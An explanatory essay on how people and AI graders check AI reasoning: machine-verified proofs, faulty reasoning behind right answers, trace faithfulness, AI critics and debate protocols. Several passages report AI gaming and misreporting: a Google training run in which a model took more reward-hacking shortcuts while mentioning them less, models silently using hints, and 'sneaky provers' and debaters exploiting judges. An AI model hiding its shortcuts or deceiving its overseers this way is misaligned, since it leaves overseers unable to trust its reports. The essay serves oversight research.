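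An outside group, Go Check Yourself, then checked the formal version. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that the group rebuilt the proof separately, ran it through three kernels, and found no missing proofs and only the three standard axioms. The group also unpacked the definitions to see whether the statement was about a Hilbert space. Mathematicians had known for decades of counterexamples in some Banach spaces, which have lengths but not necessarily angles. A formal statement about those spaces would have been true, but it would not have answered the question.

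### Proofs that nobody has understood

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Its 17.4 million lines of Lean are too many for a person to read. At one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, reading them would take more than 16 years.

The statement, by contrast, was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before this proof existed. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the rest of the check, which took about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Two of those kernels have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided the usual axioms of set theory are sound. The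 communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, told NPR that nobody understands the proof, himself included, yet he is more confident in it than in any other he has encountered (Novaknown, *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read*, 2026). A careful reading used to provide both evidence that the steps were valid and an understanding of why the theorem was true. Sutherland's position is reasonable because he has better evidence that the steps are valid than any referee could give him, though he has not learned why the theorem is true.

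In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objects that AI companies are putting technical validity above "accountability, clarity, accessibility, and understanding". It also says that no mathematician can confirm the proof with full certainty. The Lean communities have the stronger case on certainty, since the same standard would rule out nearly every long proof that people have refereed. But the complaint about understanding is harder to dismiss, because mathematicians read proofs largely to find ideas they can use, and a kernel's verdict contains none. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already written an outline of the argument, and others are trying to work out the rest.

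### What formalization can show about error rates

Formalizing an old proof in Lean also tests how well reviewers checked it, because someone has to repair or work around every gap. This may eventually provide a count of errors in a whole body of published work, which individual cases can't. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, all of them minor and correctable. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and prove the theorem another way.

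The error rate is unclear because the denominator is unclear. The project's site reports 139 source works in the plan it gave its AI agents and 715 papers and books overall. If the 47 papers are among those works, the share with a reported error is 34% by the first count and 7% by the second. Either figure could be too low, because an AI agent that works around a faulty step need not report it. The classification is also an unusual sample, because its proof is enormous and few people ever read it in full.

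### Work with no formal version

Formal checking works in mathematics because mathematicians can define exactly what they are claiming. Programmers can do the same for some software by writing a specification and proving that the program meets it, but the specification needs the same scrutiny as a theorem's statement. For example, if a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input.

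Most reasoning has no formal version. A computer could recalculate the statistics in the migraine paper that Baxt and colleagues sent to reviewers, but a kernel could not decide whether the trial had measured the right thing. There is also no agreed set of axioms for proving that a woman taking an umbrella from a café is stealing it, or that a company should enter a new market. When an AI model writes an argument of this kind, someone still has to judge its steps without a kernel.

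## How often correct AI answers rest on faulty reasoning

When proof-checking software can't verify an AI model's argument, the easiest thing left to check is the answer. Checking only the answer misses any faulty reasoning that leads to a correct one. To measure how often this happens, researchers grade the reasoning separately from the answer and count the faults behind correct answers.

### Figures from 2026

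*Reasoning Jury* (2026) did this for Nemotron 3 Super, an open AI model, on the 2026 AIME, an American school mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number below 1,000. The model gave the right answer in 80% of its attempts. A panel of AI models then read its traces and listed the defects:

| | Traces with right answers | Traces with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per trace | 0.99 | 4.86 |
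| Fatal defects per trace | 0.17 | 2.31 |

Wrong answers had far more defects on average, but right answers were four times as common. In 100 typical attempts, the 80 right answers would contain about 79 defects, 14 of them fatal, and the 20 wrong ones about 97, 46 of them fatal. A reviewer who rejected the wrong answers but didn't read the reasoning behind the right ones would miss 45% of all the defects and 23% of the fatal ones. Right answers averaged 0.17 fatal defects each, so at most 17% of them rested on a trace with a fatal defect, and fewer if some traces had several.

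The strongest models do better than this on contest problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) graded full proofs for the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, giving no credit if the argument relied on an unproved step. Claude Fable 5 completed all six. In Vals AI's test of formal proving, models write Lean proofs of 100 theorems, which Epoch AI places at graduate or advanced undergraduate level. Vals AI's *ProofBench* reports that four models had proved them all by October 29. Those models could search Lean's library and try again when a proof failed. Their scores show that they can produce a valid derivation when one is required, but don't show whether their reasoning in prose is valid without that requirement.

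AI systems still often produced faulty proofs of research-level problems in the first half of 2026. For *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), expert referees graded 39 solutions that four AI systems gave to ten research problems. Some were essentially publishable, but the best system scored only six or seven out of ten, according to *Scientific American*.

In *IMProofBench* (2025, updated July 2026), a test of research-level mathematics, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of proof tasks and scored 75% on related questions with a final answer. The gap between these rates doesn't show how many right answers had bad proofs, because the rates cover different questions and a solution can lose marks without containing a mistake. For example, a model got two points out of three for giving a sum when the problem asked for a closed formula. A better sign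 of bad reasoning is that graders judged that 10% of solutions across all models showed a fundamental misunderstanding of some concept.

Newer models have overtaken GPT-5.4, and the machine-checked proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released this autumn go well beyond these test problems. But the companies chose which proofs to publish, so we can't use them to estimate how often the same models produce a right answer with a bad proof.

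### Older figures

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues trained one model on final answers and another to imitate worked solutions. The first model's error rates imply that about 24 of every 100 solutions had wrong answers and another 15 had right answers but a bad step. If all the wrong answers also came from bad steps, checking only the answers would have missed 39% of the faulty solutions. Under the same assumption, it would have missed 28% for the second model.

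By 2025, researchers were grading full proofs written by much stronger models. Schmitt and colleagues cite two of these studies. In *Proof or Bluff*, Petrov and colleagues graded models' proofs for problems from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The Open Proof Corpus, by Dekoninck and colleagues, was among the studies that found a persistent gap between getting final answers right and proving them.

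The highest rates come from small models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 traces from three models with seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. Between 50% and 69% of their right answers had flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8 on the study's own scale. A different cutoff would give a different rate. The model with the highest rate may also have made more mistakes just because it wrote more.

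The graders' standards differed too much for these rates to show a trend.

### How much a right answer shows

Suppose that 60 of every 100 derivations are sound and always give the right answer, and that the other 40 are faulty and give it half the time. Then 80 derivations reach the right answer, and 60 of those are sound. Seeing a right answer raises the chance that the reasoning is sound from 60% to only 75%, and checking only the answers catches 20 of the 40 faulty derivations.

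If a share *s* of derivations is sound and faulty ones reach the right answer with probability *q*, a right answer comes from sound reasoning with probability *s*/(*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*). When 60% of derivations are sound, this probability is 75% if *q* is 50% and 97% if *q* is 5%.

*q* should be set higher than the chance of guessing the answer blindly, because most faulty derivations contain a lot of correct reasoning. A model can work out a few small cases, find a pattern, assume without proof that it always holds, and arrive at the correct number. When the answer is hard to guess, faulty reasoning probably reaches it more often through an unproven assumption like this than through two errors that happen to cancel.

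The calculation also assumes that the reviewer knows the right answer. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. On three tests drawn from public sources, the AI model was at fault in only four of 152 cases. The other 148 were due to defective questions, incorrect answer keys or poor grading. In one, the tension in a rope was √6*P*/18, and the model wrote *P*/(3√6). The grader gave the model zero, although the two expressions are equal.

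After the physicists' corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, although the corrected test kept only 116 of the 202 questions. On this test and the three public-source ones, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the graders had accepted. They also judged only final answers, so the corrected scores don't show whether the derivations were sound.

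Mathematics tests have similar flaws. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath's 350 very hard problems, and revised 135 and removed 12.

### Graders who can see that the answer is right

A right answer can also make graders less likely to notice bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to math problems and damaged the reasoning while keeping the right answer. They deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, removed a premise from the question or had an AI model write a circular argument. Nine AI models and 195 Americans then graded solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. The human graders saw only the easier, grade-school problems.

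| Solution | People who judged it correctly | AI models' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, right answer | 83.1% | 90.5% or more |
| Flawed reasoning, wrong answer | 80.3% | 97.4% or more |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | 74.5% | 25.2% to 83.4% |

People did slightly worse when a flawed solution ended in the right answer, and the AI models did much worse. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored lowest. Claude Fable 5 scored highest but still passed about one flawed solution in six.

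In one problem, a boy owns 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The damaged solution justifies the answer of 20 with a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and never derives it. GPT-6 Astra gave this full marks and, in its explanation, credited the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the student had not written.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues call this answer confirmation bias. The models often worked out the answer themselves, saw that the given answer matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. To test whether the answer was responsible, the researchers replaced the internal activity that a right answer produced in some open models with the activity produced by a wrong one. This reversed many of the models' verdicts.

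Some graders may not have thought that a missing step mattered, as with the omissions in Park and colleagues' moral arguments. People were close to chance on solutions with a missing step, and all the AI models did poorly too. But the instructions said that missing steps counted as flaws, and the argument about trucks fails by any reasonable standard.

The bias also affects the figures from *Reasoning Jury*, because its panel consisted of AI models. If the models were more lenient toward traces that ended in the right answer, those traces actually averaged more than 0.99 defects each.

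### Evidence on faithfulness

A trace can have valid steps without being faithful to what produced the answer, so researchers need different experiments to test faithfulness.

One way to test whether a model's reasoning trace shows how it reached its answer is to add a hint to the question, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model changes its answer to C but its trace gives an ordinary argument for C without mentioning the note, the trace has left out what changed the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, found that reasoning models often used such hints without mentioning them.

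Another method is to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several such experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones without hurting its performance on a formal reasoning task. A model that the laboratory trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace before giving a correct solution. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30% to 60% of the steps written by leading open models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

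Many of these models are small or old, and the researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that such results may not carry over to the best current ones. Outsiders can't easily find out, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces. When OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May 2026, the company released a trace summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another AI model. A mathematician can check every step of a summary like that and establish that the argument works, but can't tell from it whether the original trace was faithful, or even whether all its steps were valid.

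### People misjudge what a step depended on

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether careful readers can tell which parts of a reasoning trace mattered. They used 80 graduates and traces from two open models solving grade-school arithmetic. For each target sentence in a trace, they deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the target again. If the target's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted sentence. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the only one whose deletion changed the target's meaning.

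Participants picked correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Nobody reached 50%. People with scientific training did no better than others, and neither did people who spent longer on a question.

This is good evidence that reading a trace doesn't reveal how the model used it, but it doesn't show that people are bad at following arguments. In one example, a boy runs three sprints of 60 meters, three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the distance. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started to say something else. Deleting the sentence about distance made no difference, probably because the question already gave the distance. Someone checking the arithmetic needs the distance and can ignore the "Hmm", so the participants'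 choices would often have been sensible if the task had been to check the argument.

A trace's validity and faithfulness therefore need separate checks. A reviewer can check validity by reading the trace, but checking faithfulness usually requires an experiment, such as removing a hint or changing a step and running the model again. A reviewer who has only the finished text cannot run that experiment.

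### Google's training run

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful without making it look worse. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the reasoning too. Reward hacking means getting a good score through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. In the main results, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

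If the 26% rise means that the number of hacks grew by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. An overseer who tracked how often the model talked about hacking would have seen a large improvement while its behavior got worse.

In a comparable run without the accidental penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The result comes from one small run of a model that never became a product, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give it as an example of why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

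### What a spot check can find

Most reviewers of a long trace will check only some of its steps, even if they are checking only for validity. Suppose a trace has 200 steps, one of which is invalid. A reader who checks 20 steps at random and recognizes an invalid step 70% of the time has a 7% chance of finding the error (20/200 × 0.7). A reader who recognized every invalid step they checked would still find it only 10% of the time.

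If this reader finds no error, that is very weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. If a quarter of traces with right answers are faulty, as in the 60-in-100 example, and each faulty trace has one bad step, a spot check that finds nothing lowers the chance that a trace is faulty from 25% to about 24%.

Adding readers only slowly reduces the chance that the error goes unnoticed. Each reader misses it 93% of the time, so the probability that *n* independent readers all miss it is 0.93ⁿ. It takes 42 readers to bring this below 5%, and they would together do 840 step checks on a 200-step trace.

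Readers find errors more efficiently when they divide the steps among themselves. Ten readers who each choose 20 steps at random have a 52% chance of finding the error, because they check some steps several times and others never. If they divide the trace so that one reader checks each step, their chance is 70%. Checking the whole trace three times, with different readers each time, raises the chance to 97% and takes 600 step checks.

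Real readers don't choose steps at random, and a good sense of where errors occur can greatly improve their chances of finding one. If a reader's 20 chosen steps include the bad one half the time, that reader finds it 35% of the time, and at least one of seven independent readers finds it 95% of the time. This works only for errors that look suspicious or occur in important places. Choosing by suspicion is worse than choosing at random when the bad step is in a passage that everyone considers routine.

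### Why three reviewers are worth less than three

Journals usually rely on a few reviewers who each read the whole paper. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found about 29% of the major errors in the first paper. If three reviewers each independently have a 29% chance of finding a given error, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.71³, or 64%. Reaching 95% would take nine reviewers.

Reviewers rarely miss errors independently, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each reviewer finds 58% of familiar errors, but half of all errors are unfamiliar and nobody looks for them. Individual reviewers still find 29% of all errors on average, but three together find only 46%, and no number of reviewers would find more than half. The *BMJ* results suggest a similar pattern, since reviewers caught biased randomization much more often than other errors.

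Reading the same passages has a similar effect. If three readers all check the same 20 steps of the 200-step trace, the chance that at least one of them finds the error is 9.7%, compared with 20% if each chooses at random and 21% if they take separate passages. Adding more readers to the same 20 steps cannot raise the chance above 10%, because the error is outside those steps nine times out of ten.

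In Levy and colleagues' experiment, readers often shared a mistaken interpretation. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, which would be almost impossible if they were guessing independently. The popular choice was right on only ten of those 25, so an overseer who took agreement among readers as evidence of what the model had relied on would usually have been wrong.

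AI reviewers may have the same problem, even when they come from different companies. All nine models that Sun, Yeo and colleagues tested were worse at catching flawed reasoning when the answer was right. If several models each work out the answer and find that it matches, they have only repeated the same check of the conclusion, so their agreement adds little evidence that the steps are sound.

Even independent reviewers need a rule for combining their verdicts. Take three people with the accuracy that Sun, Yeo and colleagues measured, who catch 74.5% of flawed solutions with right answers and wrongly fault 16.9% of sound ones:

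| Rule | Flawed solutions caught | Sound solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 75% | 17% |
| Reject if any of the three objects | 98% | 43% |
| Reject if at least two object | 84% | 8% |

A majority vote helps only with flaws that most reviewers can see. Park and colleagues' crowd workers reported an error in 39% of the moral arguments with a missing step. If three such workers voted, a majority would report an error in only 34% of those arguments, fewer than a single worker would.

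## Oversight procedures that ask people to audit AI reasoning

People who design oversight procedures mostly accept that nobody will check every step of every long trace. Their proposals differ in how they choose the few steps a person will check and in what help that person gets.

### Labelling every step

Process supervision asks a person to judge an AI's reasoning one step at a time. In Lightman and colleagues' 2023 project, labelers marked each step as good, bad or neutral and stopped at the first bad one. The researchers mostly gave them solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with the best grading model so far. Errors were therefore common, which probably made them easier to notice than errors in a reliable model's output.

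If labelers keep passing the same kind of bad step, training rewards the model for writing it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that when a second person rated answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first person had called flawless, the second person gave 6% of them a much lower rating. The true share of bad answers could be higher, since both people may have missed the same faults.

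AI models now do much of this rating. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared an AI rater with people on 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using people's votes for those sentences and the AI's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so the gain may be slightly inflated. Still, it suggests that people's time is best spent where the AI is unsure, provided its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

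Some developers have given up on labelling steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had tried step-level rewards for its R1 model without success. The company had trouble defining a step, and even more trouble deciding whether one was correct. Rewarding steps also shapes what the model writes, which may not be what produced the answer. In Google's accidental training run, a penalty on the written reasoning made the model mention its shortcuts less while it took more of them.

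### AI critics

A critic is an AI model that reads a piece of work and lists possible errors. The reviewer decides whether each one is a real error, which is usually easier than finding errors unaided.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a critic, CriticGPT. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in short programs that ChatGPT had written, then compared CriticGPT's reviews with those of other contractors. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The researchers think this was mainly because people made fewer comments, which fits the suspicion that reviewers stop after a few complaints.

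Contractors who started from the critic's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone, but not more thorough than the critic's. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered out false alarms, and their reviews contained fewer imaginary bugs than the critic's. The critic's comments were also useful for deciding where to look. When the critic flagged a problem in an answer that someone had called flawless, people who read the comment agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating.

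Reviewers may look less carefully at whatever an AI critic doesn't mention. In the main experiment of *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 29 professional developers reviewed code with or without an AI review to start from. When they had one, they adopted 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the places it pointed to. The AI review saved them no time and did little to help them find the most serious problems.

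Whether this narrowing of attention does harm depends on how good the critic is. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst caught 30. A reviewer who accepted 89% of a critic's correct complaints and looked nowhere else would report 63 errors with the best system and 27 with the worst. The *BMJ*'s reviewers, working unaided, found 29 in 100 major errors, so by that standard the best system would help a reviewer greatly and the worst would be slightly worse than no system at all.

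Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. People reading AI-written moral arguments also missed omissions most often, so a human reviewer is not a reliable backup for catching them. But people notice some gaps that AI reviewers don't. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for AI agents and found that 24.6% of people's comments were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments. When three AI reviewers read the same changes, the best one raised only 3.9% of the concerns people had raised, though the AI reviewers may have raised other valid concerns.

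Litvak did not measure false alarms, but *To Err Is Human* (2025) did. Experts confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 errors that an AI checker reported in 60 papers about AI, though they sometimes disagreed about which errors were substantive. Criticisms from human reviewers also need checking. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns that a reviewer's criticism can be mathematically sound but wrong about the proof if the software that extracted the text garbled a formula.

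A reviewer should also read the critic's comments instead of relying on its verdict. In one test in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku accepted 28 faulty code changes but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. In those cases, it may have decided that the task didn't require a fix.

Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output for the sentences where it was least sure. Raters who saw its full reasoning and verdicts did well when it was right, but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Google DeepMind had warned in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that people might always defer to a persuasive explanation. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when raters saw just the search results and selected quotations. These raters were right 79.3% of the time when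 the AI was right, compared with 71.3% unaided, and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than working alone. A display that helps new auditors may therefore need retesting once they have experience.

### Training models to write checkable reasoning

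Developers can also train a model to write reasoning that is easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with grade-school math problems, after finding that training only for right answers could make solutions harder to follow. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model, the "helpful prover", for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky prover" for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They then trained the verifier on its mistakes and repeated the cycle.

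People with limited time also judged the solutions. As the provers' training went on, these judges became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions and less accurate on the sneaky prover's. Training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, because the training rewards whatever persuades people.

Even when the prover was helpful, a solution with a bad step and a right answer counted as a success, because the verifier learned to predict whether the answer was right. The method also needed problems with known answers for training.

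Later work has added an opponent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Wells and colleagues trained models to debate in front of a weaker AI judge. The models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticizes it, the first replies and a judge decides. Training models this way led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI model's feedback. The judges in both cases were AI models, so neither result shows that debate makes reasoning easier for people to check.

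### How debate narrows a dispute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI models argue in front of a human judge. In the versions most relevant to checking reasoning, the models narrow their disagreement until the judge can settle it by examining one small step.

Suppose Alice, an AI model, says 1,024 receipts add up to $51,300, and Bob, another model, says she is wrong. The judge has no time to add them up, so Alice must give separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the rest, and the judge checks that the two add up to $51,300. If Alice's overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too. Bob chooses a half to dispute, Alice splits it again, and after ten rounds only one receipt is left. The judge reads it to check whether Alice gave the right amount. If Alice was honest all along, Bob will lose whichever halves he chooses.

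The judge does ten additions and reads one receipt instead of 1,024. Arguments in words can work similarly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute over a large pull request. Bob says a function returns the wrong value, and Alice traces through it to defend it. Bob then disputes a step in her trace that relies on a software library. The argument ends with the question of which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

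The idea of debate comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, where a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. Irving and colleagues argued by analogy that a judge who reads a single argument can settle questions in a class called NP, whose answers are quick to check, like a completed sudoku. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes questions such as who would win certain board games if both sides played perfectly. Nobody could read through every possible game, but the judge can watch two expert players play one and see who wins.

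*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge needs to read. Suppose a calculation uses *s* logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down every gate's output, and Bob names one gate whose output he says is wrong. The judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, and three more for that gate's output and two inputs. For about a million gates, the total is 23 bits.

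This is a much better use of a reader's time than a spot check. In the earlier 200-step example, a reader who checked 20 random steps had a 7% chance of finding the one error. If Bob knows where the error is and points to it, the same reader has a 70% chance of finding it by checking only that step.

But Bob will also object when Alice is right, because he wants to win. He can choose the valid step that looks most suspicious, so the judge's false-alarm rate on that step may be far higher than on an average one. A judge who can't reliably tell a strange but valid step from a bad one will reject good work.

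### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The receipts example works because Bob can add. If he knows Alice is wrong but not where, he can't choose which half to dispute. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob runs a quick test that proves it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice then splits her claim in two. She says the number has no factor between 2 and some large number *X*, and none between *X* and the square root of the number. Bob knows at least one part is false, but he would have to locate a factor to say which, and that could take longer than the age of the universe.

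In this case Bob could show the judge his test. On many other questions, he may have no such short argument and can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. An honest debater with a long, correct argument could face the same objection. This is the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, it arose naturally in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

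*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes an earlier protocol that avoids the problem by making Alice write out her full argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a manageable amount of computation. However, Alice can no longer leave out the parts nobody disputes, and for a complicated question the full argument may be too long to write.

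The 2025 protocol keeps the narrowing but changes Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If Alice has hidden a flaw so well that neither of them can find it, Bob wins by giving low probabilities to many of her claims, because she can't show which probability is unreasonable.

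However, Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. Small doubts about each step of a long proof can add up until the whole looks more likely wrong than right, even though no single probability is far off. The protocol therefore guarantees a win for an honest Alice only if her argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in these probabilities don't much affect the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation as reasonable because human judgments of each claim are imprecise anyway. But it makes the protocol badly suited to long chains of reasoning in which every step matters, unless Alice can find a more stable argument.

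An early version of the paper itself contained an error that was hard to see. Its definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. The last three of the six current authors found and corrected the error.

### Debate with human judges

Most experiments with people compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Judges were right 84% of the time with human debaters and 74% with a human consultant. With AI, they were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, so debate made no clear difference. The AI debaters of that time were much worse than the human ones at finding useful quotations.

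*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI debate helped people judge claims about COVID-19 more than consultancy did. The benefits were largest for people who already accepted the scientific consensus, who arguably needed help least.

Carro and colleagues ran the largest recent study, which had five experiments and 507 participants in all. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as past supersonic airliners. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims, each writing three short arguments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterwards, while with a consultant it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

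This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The percentages fit 53 correct judges out of 92 after debate and 39 out of 80 after consultancy. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started well below 50%, so some of its improvement may only have been a return to chance level. Combining several judges' answers and giving confident judges more weight did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer added nothing.

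In one condition, Jain and colleagues also showed raters two AI write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. Seeing both made raters less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but they were no more accurate overall than unaided raters.

None of this tests the most promising part of the theory, in which a judge follows a dispute down to one step and checks it. Carro and colleagues' judges instead read a fixed exchange and decided which side was more convincing. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using debate or a similar protocol in production.

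### Honest arguments with a slant

Even if debate always produced the right verdict, a debater could still influence the judge's other beliefs by choosing which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and Alice wins by honestly arguing that it is. But she picks evidence that suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although the debate is not about the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but may also blame the maintenance crew.

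They prove that this can happen in a mathematical model of debate. Alice reports a probability in each round, and Bob can challenge her only if it is too far off. By shifting every report slightly in one direction, she can pass on more and more information about the other question without hurting her chance of winning. As a partial remedy, the researchers let Bob challenge the average error over many rounds, which makes a small but steady shift easier to detect. A longer window lets him catch smaller shifts but gives the judge more work. The remedy works against this trick but not against slanted evidence in general.

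This work shows a limit of checking an argument step by step. Every step in Alice's argument can be valid, in which case a reviewer who checks them all will find nothing wrong. No judge took part, so the work doesn't show how easily people would be misled.

### Changing the reviewer's task

Some cheaper changes leave the AI alone and alter what the reviewer does. The evidence for them varies:

| Change | Tested with people? |
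|---|---|
| Hide the conclusion until the reviewer has judged the steps | No. Inferred from experiments on belief bias |
| Have reviewers commit to their own answer first | Yes, for reliance on AI advice, but not for finding bad steps |
| Use a checklist or form | Yes, mainly for trial reports and software |
| Train readers to explain each line to themselves | Yes, for students' understanding of proofs |
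| Give each reviewer a different range of steps | No. Inferred from arithmetic |
| Slip known errors into the work | Partly. Researchers did this with radiologists, but not to monitor auditors of AI reasoning |

Hiding the conclusion should stop reviewers from approving a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. The gain may be modest, since people who graded flawed solutions in a study by Sun, Yeo and colleagues did only six points worse when the final answer was right. Many traces also reveal the answer early, and reviewers who can't see an implausible conclusion lose a useful warning that the reasoning may be wrong. They could keep that warning by judging the steps first, then seeing the conclusion and having a chance to recheck the steps.

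Asking people to decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance, according to research that Jain and colleagues cite. But it could backfire when people are checking an AI's reasoning step by step, because a reviewer whose own answer matches the AI's has a new reason to skip the reasoning. AI graders often made that mistake with flawed solutions that had right answers. On the problems where oversight matters most, the reviewer may also be unable to work out an answer beforehand.

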